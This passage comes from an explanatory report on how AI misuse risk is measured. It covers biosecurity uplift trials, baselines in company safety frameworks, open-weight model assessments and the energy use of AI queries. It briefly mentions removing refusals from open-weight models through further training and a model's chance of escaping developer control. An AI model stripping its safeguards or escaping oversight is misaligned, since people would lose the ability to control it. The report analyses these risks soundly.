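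| Time | The limit, and how long people actually took | 15 to 30 minutes for experts, up to 1.5 hours for novices (Zhang and colleagues) |
| Instructions | Whether people and models received the same task | One section missing from the human version (Zhang and colleagues) |

Liu and colleagues paid their experts a flat fee, which gives people a reason to finish quickly, although the experts seem to have used nearly all the time they had. Zhang and colleagues paid their non-technical novices $28 an hour, which removes that incentive.

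The missing instructions affected the long virology task on which novices showed no uplift. Three of the ten grading criteria for the task's last part covered the omitted section. Zhang and colleagues graded people on the other seven criteria but models on all ten, so their scores on that part are not strictly comparable.

### Why beating experts does not measure added risk

An expert's score doesn't show how a novice would have done without AI. Anthropic compares models with experts to judge how much the models know, but not how useful they are. On the molecular biology test, novices with AI did worse than experts but better than novices without AI. Comparing the AI-assisted novices only with experts would miss this uplift.

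The expert comparison also leaves out how many people the model helps. Few people have a virologist's skills, so a model slightly worse than a virologist could add more risk than a slightly better one if far more people could use it. A model that outperforms every virologist adds little risk if its only users are virologists who could already do the work.

A test may also omit the hard part of the work. It is easier to write exam questions about a failed experiment than to test whether someone can keep cells alive for a week. In the Active Site trial, novices with leading models still rarely completed the core laboratory tasks. Anthropic similarly says in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview that even a perfect written protocol would leave a significant gap between having the instructions and carrying them out.

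Tests can also underestimate models. Liu and colleagues had an OpenAI model write programs for a real laboratory robot to assemble DNA, with a person loading the programs and passing back any error messages. All three attempts worked, a higher success rate than in simulation. The researchers think the model did better because it had to keep making corrections until the program ran, whereas in simulation it did not always check its work.

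Most people have no expert to ask. A virologist might turn away or report a suspicious stranger, and could not answer questions all day. If a model gives anyone advice of similar quality, scarce expertise becomes widely available. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* raises this concern about the skills measured by the virology test, which a trained virologist could also use to make a weapon.

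The reply makes it reasonable to treat expert-level scores as a warning sign. But it depends on people being able to use the advice, and the novices' results show that they often fail to use much of it. On the molecular biology test, a model alone scored almost twice as high as the novices with AI. Measuring the added risk still requires a trial that compares people who have the model with similar people who don't.

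### Whether experts gain from AI

Most uplift trials recruit novices, but studying experts first may give earlier warning. Experts know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, so they may benefit from a new model long before novices do. If a company waits for novices to succeed before it adds safeguards, experts may already have been using the model's capabilities for some time. Some past attackers had scientific training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which made chemical and biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate degrees in science, and a senior US biodefence researcher probably carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks.

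The main argument for continuing to focus on novices is that they are so numerous. Suppose one person in a million wants to cause mass deaths. In a population of 300 million, that is 300 people, but among 200,000 people with biology doctorates the expected number is only 0.2. Even if AI raised those experts' chance of success from zero to 100%, it would add only 0.2 successful attacks on average. Raising the success rate of the 300 by less than 0.07 percentage points would add just as many.

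This calculation assumes that experts are no more likely than other people to attempt an attack, and that their attacks would do no more damage. Changing either assumption could reverse the result. The case for using expert trials as an early warning doesn't depend on these numbers, because it assumes only that experts benefit sooner.

A small relative gain for a capable group can be a large absolute one. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* makes this point about states and similarly well-equipped organisations. For example, if AI raises a novice's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3%, the chance triples. If it raises an expert team's chance from 40% to 50%, the chance grows by only a quarter, but the gain of 10 percentage points is 50 times as large as the novice's. The review recommends reporting uplift separately for each level of expertise, since an average over both groups would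 hide the difference between them.

Half of the participants in OpenAI's GPT-4 trial were experts with doctorates, and half were students. Access to the model raised the experts' average accuracy score by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that experts benefit more.

Anthropic has since tested biologists with much stronger models, including Claude Mythos Preview. In that trial, PhD-level biologists without weapons experience had 16 hours to write a protocol for a difficult virology procedure. Six had only the internet, and 12 also had the model. The protocols written with the model were significantly better, but they still averaged 4.3 critical failures out of a possible 18, any one of which would have ruined the procedure. The model alone averaged 4.0 over five runs, so adding a biologist did not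 visibly improve the result.

Anthropic also asks specialists to rate how much a model helps on a scale from 0 (no more than textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading expert). The median rating for Mythos Preview was 2, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time, and nobody gave it a 4. Such ratings depend heavily on the rater. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1, two chemistry experts judged it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. Several specialists who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most where they knew least, but one warned that people may fail to notice errors outside their field.

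In an exercise with Mythos 5.1, five biologists with doctorates each worked with a specialist in language models to plan a defence against an invented crop disease. Two of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. The teams with plant disease specialists scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs. This suggests that AI narrowed the gap between the two kinds of biologist. The exercise does not show how much either kind gained, because every team had AI.

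MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* recommends that Anthropic enlarge its human-run evaluations. The review notes that Anthropic already treats the model as significantly helpful to people with basic technical training, so the company's assessment now depends on whether the model can replace or speed up experts.

Expert trials are hard to enlarge because experts are scarce and expensive. Experts also vary more than novices do. A recent graduate and a laboratory head with 20 years of experience may both count as experts, so an unlucky split in a small trial can badly distort the result. Suppose four experts would score 30, 45, 60 and 75 without AI, and each would gain 10 points with it. If the two weakest get the AI, their group averages 47.5 and the control group averages 67.5, so AI would appear to lower scores by 20 points.

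A crossover design avoids this problem by comparing each expert with themselves. Each expert completes one task with only the internet and another, equally difficult task with both the internet and AI. In the example, all four experts would show a 10-point gain, however much they differed from one another. Half the experts start with AI and half without it, so that practice or tiredness does not favour either condition. The tasks must differ enough that experts who start with AI cannot use what they learned from it on the second task.

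## Whether AI that already exists belongs in the baseline

Most of the trials described so far did not let the control group use AI. Outside a trial, people can usually use existing models, so a company assessing a new model has to decide whether to include them in its baseline.

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, distinguish a post-AI baseline, which includes whichever available models do most to enable the risk, from a pre-AI baseline, such as a world with only the technology of 2023. They reviewed AI developers' safety policies and found that developers are inconsistent about specifying which baseline they use.

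A 2023 baseline is only loosely "pre-AI", since GPT-4 came out in March of that year. This may not matter much for biological weapons, because OpenAI's trial of GPT-4 found at most a mild improvement over using the internet alone. For harms that 2023 models could already cause, such as cheap fake text, the baseline leaves out part of what AI has added.

The post-AI baseline suits a decision about a single release because it isolates what that release changes, which is all the developer controls. If an attacker can already download an equally useful open-weight model (one whose parameters are public), withholding the new model would not stop the attack, but it would deprive everyone else of the new model's benefits.

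The pre-AI baseline suits decisions about AI as a whole. A government deciding whether to make DNA suppliers screen orders needs to know how much easier AI has made a biological attack. It would learn little from the finding that this month's model is about as useful to attackers as last month's.

### How small increases accumulate

Suppose risk is 100 before ten releases, and each release raises the existing risk by 10%.

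| After release | Total risk | Rise since the previous release | Rise since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 146 | 10% | 46% |
| 5 | 161 | 10% | 61% |
| 8 | 214 | 10% | 114% |
| 10 | 259 | 10% | 159% |

Total risk ends at 2.6 times its starting level, yet no developer using a post-AI baseline reports an increase of more than 10%. The steps also grow even though the percentage stays constant, from 10 points for the first release to 24 for the tenth. Limiting each release to a fixed number of points would slow the growth but not stop it, since ten releases that each add 10 points would still double the risk.

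If a regulator instead limited the rise since the start to 50%, the fifth release would break the limit. A developer that knows only the rise since the previous release cannot tell whether its model is the first in the series or the fifth.

Limits on single releases also encourage companies to add risk in smaller steps. Under a limit of 15%, a company could not release a model that adds 21% to the baseline risk, but it could reach the same total by releasing two models in succession that each add 10%. Simultaneous releases cause a similar problem. If five companies all use January's models as their baseline and each adds 10 points to a risk of 100, the total reaches 150 before anyone updates the baseline.

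Actual risk does not necessarily rise with every release, because defences can improve and a new model may draw users away from a more dangerous one. The example shows only that a series of post-AI reports could not reveal a rise if one happened. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state their baseline, disclose more about the factors that affect risk, and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers of open-weight models, who cannot withdraw a model after release, periodically review whether the cumulative trend in capabilities has changed the appropriate threshold for release.

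### Competitors in company safety frameworks

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published AI safety frameworks, which set out the capabilities that would require stronger protections. Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) found that at least six of the thirteen referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

| Company | Provision in its 2025 framework |
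|---|---|
| Anthropic | May lower its safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | May adjust its safeguards if another developer's system has high-risk capabilities without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | May adjust security for a model whose capabilities resemble those of public models with weaker security |
| Meta | Treats a model as critical only if the harmful scenario would not occur without that particular model |
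| Microsoft | Considers what a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | Looks for material uplift beyond public research and existing tools, such as internet search |

Amazon's "existing tools" might include other AI models, but the control group in its 2026 trial had a traditional search engine, so the trial's baseline was closer to a pre-AI one. Of these provisions, Meta's test is the hardest for a model to fail. If two models could each enable the same attack, the attack would not depend on either one, so the test, read literally, would classify neither as critical.

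Anthropic broadened its provision over time. In 2023 the company allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", and only in consultation with governments. From October 2024 it could loosen them if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. OpenAI's first framework, also from 2023, had no such provision, but the company added one in April 2025.

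Anthropic argued that in such a case the increase in risk attributable to it would be small. It promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and to press the US government to act. OpenAI argued that a rival without safeguards could raise the baseline risk and limit how much its own safeguards could achieve. As conditions, it said it would rigorously confirm the situation, publicly announce any change, avoid meaningfully increasing overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it would still let OpenAI lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer.

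Williams and colleagues suggest another motive, which does not appear in any of the frameworks. Safeguards cost money and take time, so a company that keeps them while its rivals do not may lose business.

### What a company would have to establish

To use this argument, a company has to show that the rival model has passed the capability threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker than its own, and that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk. According to Williams and colleagues, the companies did not explain in their frameworks how they would show any of this.

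It is hard for a company to judge even its own models' capabilities, as Anthropic found with Claude Opus 4. A company may know a rival's model only through published scores, which can come from different tests or exaggerate performance. OpenAI and Anthropic have evaluated each other's models, and such cooperation would help, but a company cannot count on it from every rival.

Safeguards are even harder to judge from outside. Developers keep some of them secret, and a model's behaviour may not reveal measures taken before its release. A company that overlooks these measures will underestimate its rival's safeguards. If it also overestimates the rival's capabilities, the two errors do not cancel out, because both make it easier for the company to justify weakening its own safeguards.

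Whether total risk stays level also depends on the kind of harm. For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues list three conditions for total risk to stay level, without claiming that the list is complete. Attackers must know about the riskier model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. An attacker may know only the more famous chatbot, or may lack the hardware and skill to run an open-weight model. Two models with different strengths may also enable something together that neither could do alone.

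Harm from accidents, such as dangerous medical advice, is likely to grow with the number of people exposed. Suppose two chatbots have ten million users each, one with weak safeguards and one with strong ones. Bad advice from the first injures 20 people per million users, and bad advice from the second injures two per million, for a total of 220 people. If the second company weakens its safeguards to match the first, the total rises to 400, even though its chatbot is no worse than one that was already available.

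The argument for including existing AI in the baseline is weakest for loss of control, because a second dangerous system adds to the risk from the first. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping its developer's control, a second model with the same independent chance nearly doubles the risk that at least one escapes.

The argument for including existing AI in the baseline is strongest when an attacker already knows about and can run an open-weight model of the same ability. Refusing to help that person protects nobody if the refusing model has nothing extra to offer. Biosecurity offers a partial parallel. If several laboratories already work with a virus, one more may add fairly little risk compared with a laboratory that starts work on a new virus. But those laboratories are strictly regulated, which limits the risk each one adds.

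### Anthropic's policy in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February. Version 3.4 took effect in July and was still listed as the newest on 2 December. Anthropic presents the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused to improve safety while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It therefore separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own.

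The policy contains both kinds of baseline. A model reaches the capability threshold for new chemical or biological weapons if a well-funded team could use it for work that would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Anthropic explains in a footnote that "otherwise" could mean, for example, in a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. Under that reading, a model can still reach the threshold even if a rival's model reached it first.

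When Anthropic decides whether to go ahead despite a risk, it may argue that its own systems add relatively little to the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If it considers the industry-wide risk high and relies partly on this argument, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors and how the comparison affected its assessment. It must also explain what benefits it expects from continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve the risk report. Otherwise, only the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy need to approve it.

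Much of the argument depends on the word "unavoidably". A company that treats its rivals' behaviour as fixed will conclude that its own restraint achieves little. If each rival reasons the same way, their own decisions create part of the risk they all call unavoidable. Anthropic partly allows for this by making some commitments depend on what competitors do. For example, if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

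The company must also publish a risk report every three to six months and analyse the absolute risk that remains for each threat after its safeguards. It promises to acknowledge significant absolute risks even when its own marginal contribution is small. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says these reports cover both overall and marginal risk, and *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi (2026), confirms that the August 2026 report covered both. Reporting both makes a series of small increases easier to notice, although it does not cap the total.

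### Beam and Kimi K3

The American company Reflection AI used a post-AI baseline to assess its first open-weight model, Beam, in November 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) sets out the company's aim of adding no risk beyond what is already in the ecosystem. Reflection rates a model's effect on a risk as "Limited" if it does not materially worsen the threat relative to comparable open-weight models. It gave Beam that rating for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

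A model can be rated "Critical" for cyberattacks only if it makes a decisive contribution that would have been impossible with an already released open model or a leading model that lacks robust safeguards. If one of those existing models is equally capable, a new model cannot be rated Critical, however dangerous both may be.

Reflection's biology tests show how much the baseline matters. Reflection compared Beam with 12 models, including Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The expert figures are reference scores for specialists, most of whom answered only questions matched to their expertise.

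| Test | Beam | Kimi K3 | Expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 48.5% | 59.3% | 33% |
| World-Class Biology | 37.9% | 47.9% | 14% |
| Virology, text questions only | 52.0% | 50.5% | 21.1% |
| Human pathogens | 61.0% | 60.0% | 31% |

Beam scores far higher than the experts on every test. Compared with Kimi K3, it scores about ten points lower on two tests and slightly higher on the others. Readers might find Beam alarming if they saw only the experts' scores, but unremarkable if they saw only Kimi K3's.

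Reflection also ran a small human trial. An outside firm recruited participants with no more than an undergraduate education and no background in science or technology. Ten used a pre-release version of Beam and ten used Kimi K3, without knowing which model they had. They had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous historical virus, and did no laboratory work. An expert graded the plans on 14 weighted criteria. Part of the score depended on how many of the necessary stages a plan got through.

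The mean score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but the median was zero in both groups because nine of the ten people with Beam and eight of the ten with Kimi K3 scored zero. One person with Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Without that person, the Kimi K3 mean would have been about 1.1. If that person had swapped places with someone who scored zero with Beam, and both had kept their scores, the means would have been about 6.0 with Beam and 1.0 with Kimi K3. The apparent safety advantage could therefore reflect which model one unusual participant received.

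Reflection AI acknowledges that the result is not statistically significant and that one outlier strongly affects it, but still treats it as evidence of a slight safety advantage over Kimi K3. It also concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial had no internet-only group, and participants could rely only on their assigned model, so it did not measure uplift over the internet.

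The low scores are some evidence that Beam alone gives novices very little uplift. No control group could score below zero, so a group's average uplift cannot exceed its average score. But ten people are too few to show that novices in general would score this badly with Beam. When one person in ten scores above zero, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from less than 1% to about 45%. People who could combine the model with the internet might also do better.

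Reflection does not explain in its account of the trial why it chose Kimi K3 rather than another open model. Kimi K3 had the highest scores of the 13 models on the molecular biology and World-Class Biology tests and on a task about evading DNA screening. Those scores make it a reasonable baseline for testing whether Beam exceeds what attackers can already download, but they also make Beam more likely to look safe than it would against a weaker model. A non-scientist's score of 56 with Kimi K3, a freely available model, is arguably the most worrying result of the trial, yet it counts in Beam's favour because Kimi K3 is the baseline.

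Refusals might explain part of the difference. In a separate test, Beam refused 64.6% of high-risk biology requests, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 35.9%. But Tse and colleagues warn that users can often remove such safeguards from an open-weight model with a little further training. They recommend that developers assess what a well-resourced person could extract from a modified model. A trial of two models as released may miss a danger that appears only after someone removes the refusals.

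Tse and colleagues recommend that the baseline for an open-weight model include both existing tools and proprietary models. The developer of a proprietary model can monitor users, block accounts and repair weaknesses, so an open-weight model with the same capabilities can still add risk. Tse and colleagues therefore argue for treating open-weight models as dangerous at a lower level of capability than proprietary ones.

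### Baselines set by rules

Regulators can choose the baseline instead of leaving it to companies. European transport regulation has a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", which engineers apply especially to railways. Williams and colleagues cite a definition under which a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

The railway rule resembles a post-AI baseline, since both compare something new with what already exists. But a new signalling system usually replaces an old one, so total risk does not rise if the new system is no more dangerous. A new AI model is usually added to those already in use, so it can raise total risk even if it is no more dangerous than they are. The railway rule also uses the state of the art as its standard, which becomes stricter as safety improves, whereas a clause that lets a company follow its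 least careful rival can weaken the standard. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Williams and colleagues read its Commitment 6 as letting companies take open-weight models into account when they assess security risks. This reasoning is plausible for theft, because a thief gains little from stealing a model if a better one is free to download. Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether companies may reason the same way about safety risks, which the code covers in a separate commitment.

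Small differences in wording can change which models such a rule covers. One developer's *Safety Security Framework* (2025) requires protections for unreleased model weights only if the model's capabilities are "not inferior to those of at least one open-weight model" on the market. Read literally, this covers any model that matches the weakest open-weight model, which includes nearly every new model. If the rule is meant to compare models with the best open-weight model, it covers far fewer. The argument about theft supports this narrower reading, since a thief with a choice of free models would take the best.

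California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) uses something closer to a pre-AI baseline. Its definition of catastrophic risk, as enacted in 2025, excludes risk from information that a model provides if the public can get substantially similar information from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). A developer can therefore cite a textbook or a website as the alternative source, but not a rival's chatbot. The exclusion covers only information, so it does not settle the baseline for a model that carries out a cyberattack itself. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets this law and others like it.

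The California rule prevents developers from using one another's models as an excuse. But a developer could weaken the rule by citing web pages that people wrote with chatbots as a source other than a foundation model.

### When several developers cause the same harm

If several developers each make the same harm possible, assessors who use a post-AI baseline can end up excusing all of them. Suppose three companies release models that could each enable the same attack. Each company can truthfully say that the attack would still be possible without its model. Against this baseline, the marginal risk of each model is zero, although the three together have made the attack possible.

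The problem is less severe when the risks are small and independent. In the table, each of three developers has the same chance of causing a catastrophe, and the marginal risk is the risk one developer adds when the other two are already active.

| Chance for each developer | Total risk from all three | Marginal risk of each | Sum of the marginal risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.97% | 0.98 points | 2.94 points |
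| 50% | 87.5% | 12.5 points | 37.5 points |
| 100% | 100% | 0 points | 0 points |

At 1%, the three marginal risks add up to almost the entire total, so no developer can use the others as an excuse. They add up to less than half of the total at 50% and none of it at 100%, so the excuse becomes more effective as the danger increases.

The models' failures are probably not independent if the companies use similar technology. If all three models share a flaw and would fail together, removing one may barely change the chance of a failure, even when each has only a 1% chance of failing. On the other hand, another competitor may push the others to take more risks, and a calculation that holds their behaviour fixed leaves out this effect.

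Using a pre-AI baseline excuses no developer, but it counts some of the risk more than once. In the 50% row, each developer adds 50 percentage points of risk compared with a world without any of the three. These sum to 150 points, but the total risk is 87.5%. Neither baseline divides the total correctly among the developers, so assigning responsibility requires a further rule.

Courts have faced this problem with asbestos. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends time at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mining company could argue that the worker would have become ill anyway. Some jurisdictions still drop the but-for test in such cases and hold every company liable. An AI company that weakens a safeguard because a rival has none might face similar liability, especially since adopting the safeguard showed that the company had foreseen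 the risk.

Those who favor assessing marginal risk reply that the absolute risk of a rare catastrophe is very hard to measure, and Williams and colleagues agree that the marginal approach is generally sensible.

Absolute risk is hard to estimate, but that is not a reason to use competitors' models as the baseline. A company that does so needs information about those models' capabilities and safeguards, which is also hard to get. A trial with an internet-only control group requires neither that information nor an estimate of absolute risk, and it still measures how much AI adds to people's ability to do harm. Where absolute risk matters, a company can describe it in words or give a wide range, as long as it states how uncertain the estimate is.

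## Comparing the energy of one AI request

The best-known claim about AI's energy use is that asking a chatbot a question takes ten times as much electricity as a Google search. As misuse trials often do, it uses a search engine as the baseline. The ratio comes from estimates of about 3 watt-hours for the chatbot, enough to run a 100-watt television for just under two minutes, and 0.3 watt-hours for the search. Both estimates were shaky when people first combined them, and both are now old.

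### Where the ten-times claim came from

The search figure comes from a blog post in which Google (2009) rejected claims that a search used half as much energy as boiling a kettle. The company put the average search at 0.3 watt-hours, including work done beforehand, such as building the index.

The chatbot figure comes from de Vries (2023), in *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence*. The chairman of Alphabet, Google's parent company, had said that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times more than a keyword search. De Vries multiplied Google's figure of 0.3 watt-hours per search by ten to get about 3. The tenfold ratio between the two figures is therefore the chairman's estimate of relative cost. Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Misinformation by Omission* that he had no connection to OpenAI or to Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's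 computing, so his information about ChatGPT was second-hand.

De Vries had a separate check, an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that ChatGPT used 564 megawatt-hours a day in early 2023 to answer 195 million requests, or at most 2.9 watt-hours per request. But Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use* traces this estimate to an assumption that each answer ran to 2,000 tokens, or about 1,500 words. In a large set of real chatbot conversations, the average answer was under 300 tokens.

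Epoch AI redid the calculation in 2025 for GPT-4o, then the main ChatGPT model. It assumed an answer of 500 tokens and 200 billion arithmetic operations per token, or 100 trillion in total. An Nvidia H100 chip could do these in a tenth of a second at full speed. Chips run far below full speed when processing requests, so Epoch AI assumed 10% and got one second of chip time. A chip and its share of the server and building draw up to 1,500 watts, and Epoch AI assumed 70% of that on average. One second at 1,050 watts is about 0.3 watt-hours, the same as Google's figure for a search.

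By then the older claim had spread widely. *Powering Intelligence*, a report by the US electricity research institute EPRI, compared 2.9 watt-hours for a ChatGPT request with 0.3 for a search. Newspapers repeated the comparison, including The Star in *Power grab* (2024). Luccioni and colleagues looked at 100 news articles about ChatGPT's energy use that were online in April 2025. They found that 53 gave the 3 watt-hour figure or said that a request uses ten times as much energy as a search, and only five called for transparency or caution.

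### Changing either number

*Estimating the Increase in Emissions caused by AI-augmented Search* (2024) used a chatbot figure close to the one from de Vries but a much lower search figure, and estimated that a chatbot request uses about 60 times as much energy as a search. For the search figure, the paper starts from Google's 0.3 watt-hours and assumes that servers became 6.7 times as efficient over 12 years, and that cooling and other overheads fell from 16% to 10% of the computers' own energy use. These adjustments give 0.042 watt-hours, which the paper rounds to 0.04.

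The 0.04 figure was calculated rather than measured, and it assumes that a search still needs as much computation as it did in 2009. Luccioni and colleagues note that search engines then matched text in simpler ways, whereas they now use models of the same broad type as chatbots. The extra computation could cancel some or all of the gain in efficiency. In *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025) say that 0.3 is probably too high for a search today, but that they know of no newer public disclosure.

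Better evidence of the chatbot's energy use has since appeared. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used data from Google's own machines and found that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant took 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) quotes a similar figure from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of 0.34 watt-hours for the average ChatGPT query, but Altman did not explain how the company arrived at it.

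| Chatbot figure | Energy | Ratio to a 0.3 Wh search | Ratio to a 0.04 Wh search |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2023 (de Vries) | 3 Wh | 10 | 75 |
| ChatGPT, average (Altman) | 0.34 Wh | 1.1 | 8.5 |
| Gemini, median (Elsworth and colleagues) | 0.24 Wh | 0.8 | 6 |

So a chatbot may use a fifth less energy than a search or 75 times as much. The result changes about 12-fold down a column and 7.5-fold across a row, so correcting only one of the two numbers still leaves a large error.

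Replacing a 0.04 watt-hour search with a 0.24 watt-hour prompt multiplies the energy by six but adds only 0.2 watt-hours. Someone who did this 50 times a day would use an extra 10 watt-hours a day, while the average US household uses over 28,000, according to Epoch AI.

Both figures in a comparison should also come from about the same time. Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy used by the median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, which implies about 8 watt-hours in May 2024. That is about 26 times the energy of a 0.3 watt-hour search, whereas the May 2025 figure is 0.8 times. The May 2025 figure is also becoming outdated, since energy per AI task has recently been falling at least tenfold a year, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

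### What the measurement counts

Google's study contains two energy figures for the median Gemini prompt, 0.24 and 0.10 watt-hours. They differ mainly in the system boundary, which is what is included in the measurement. The higher figure has four parts.

| Component | Energy per prompt |
|---|---|
| AI chips while working | 0.14 Wh |
| Ordinary processors and memory in the same machines | 0.06 Wh |
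| Machines kept idle for busy periods and breakdowns | 0.02 Wh |
| Cooling, power conversion and other overheads | 0.02 Wh |
| Total | 0.24 Wh |

The lower figure, 0.10 watt-hours, covers only the active AI chips in the most efficient tenth of Google's data centres, a selection meant to imitate earlier laboratory tests that kept chips very busy. Including all the data centres raises the figure for the chips alone to 0.14 watt-hours, and using the wider boundary raises the total to 0.24. That total still leaves out training, the user's device and the networks outside Google.

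A comparison between a chatbot request and a search is fair only if both energy figures cover the same parts of the system. If the search figure stays at 0.3 watt-hours, the two Gemini results are 0.8 and 0.33 times as large, so someone who wanted the chatbot to look efficient could more than halve its apparent energy use by choosing the figure that leaves more out.

It is impossible to tell whether the 2009 search figure meets this condition. Google counted the servers' work on each search and the building of the index, but did not mention cooling or idle machines. If the figure omits them, a search used more energy than Google reported, and the ratio of 0.8 is too high. But building the index is a little like training a model, which the Gemini figure excludes. Excluding it would lower the search figure and raise the ratio. The 2024 paper's adjustment for cooling makes sense only if the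 original figure included cooling, and Google never said it did.

The search figure is an average, while the Gemini figure is a median. Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a few very demanding prompts pull the average up. They ranked Google's models by energy per prompt, found the model that handled the middle prompt, and reported that model's average.

In a simulation, Oviedo and colleagues found a median of 0.31 watt-hours for an ordinary query, but they estimate that a billion such queries take 0.73 gigawatt-hours, an average of 0.73 watt-hours each. Part of the gap comes from a 31% allowance for spare machines, uneven demand and networking. Without it, the average is about 0.56 watt-hours, still 1.8 times the median. If the same ratio held for Gemini, its average prompt would take about 0.43 watt-hours, 1.4 times as much as the 2009 search. Gemini's average may be closer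 to its median than that, since Google's median already averages over all the prompts one model handled.

*TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collected 134 published estimates of the energy of AI tasks and recorded what each one counts. Of the 132 that give an energy value, 127 count the AI chips, but only one fully counts idle machines. Five don't state what they count, including OpenAI's estimate of 0.34 watt-hours. Bahi then scaled the estimates so that they all covered servers and building overheads. For a short chat answer, they still ranged from 0.03 to 3.3 watt-hours because they covered models of very different sizes and dates. But the five estimates for the standard ChatGPT or Gemini model, or for a typical large commercial service, all fell between 0.24 and 0.42 watt-hours.

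Scaling a figure to include missing components does not correct for every difference between measurements. When Bahi adjusted Google's 0.10 watt-hours this way, the result was 0.17 instead of 0.24, because the adjustment did not account for Google's unusually efficient data centres. How busy the machines are matters even more in laboratory tests. Commercial services process many requests together, and Oviedo and colleagues estimate that tests without this and other standard optimisations overstate energy use by 4 to 20 times. For Llama 3.1 70B, a test that handled one request at a time gave about 1 watt-hour, compared with 0.04 or 0.05 in tests closer to commercial conditions.

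Oviedo and colleagues work for Microsoft, and Elsworth and colleagues work for Google. Both companies benefit from low figures. Epoch AI reached nearly the same number from public information, so the estimates for a simple text query are unlikely to be off by a factor of ten. The agreement does not extend to longer requests.

### Reasoning, agents and video

Oviedo and colleagues (*Joule*, 2026) also simulated the long responses of reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. A typical response had 300 tokens in the ordinary case and 5,000 in the long case, and the median energy rose from 0.31 to 3.91 watt-hours. The ratio to the 2009 search figure therefore rises from about 1 to 13, with no change to the baseline, the boundary or the hardware. The 3.91 figure is probably too low, because the researchers assumed that a server maintains its speed through very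 long answers, when it actually slows down.

A reader who sees only "one AI query" cannot tell which of these figures applies. Bahi's reference values cover more kinds of request.

| Request | Reference value | Range | Multiple of a short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 Wh | 0.16–0.99 Wh | 1 |
| One image | 1.2 Wh | 0.63–13 Wh | 3.6 |
| Question about a long document | 2.9 Wh | 2.5–6.0 Wh | 8.5 |
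| Reasoning answer | 4.7 Wh | 1.1–34 Wh | 14 |
| Short video | 124 Wh | 4.3–944 Wh | 360 |
| Task for a coding agent | 150 Wh | 60–290 Wh | 440 |

The last two rows are much less certain than the first. The highest video estimate is 220 times the lowest, and all the estimates are for open models, because no company has published measurements for its own video system. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* cites an IEA figure of about 115 watt-hours for a six-second video. That figure is close to the reference value, but the range is so wide that the match could be a coincidence.

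The agent figure is one analyst's estimate from his own usage logs. An agent calls the model many times and rereads its earlier work at each step, and no company discloses how much energy the rereading takes. The analyst tried values from 1% to 25% of the energy needed to read new text, which explains most of the range in his estimate. Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?* reports lower IEA figures, from several to tens of watt-hours. These figures count only the energy used by the chips, and they describe a smaller job, because the IEA defines an agentic request as four to six calls to the model.

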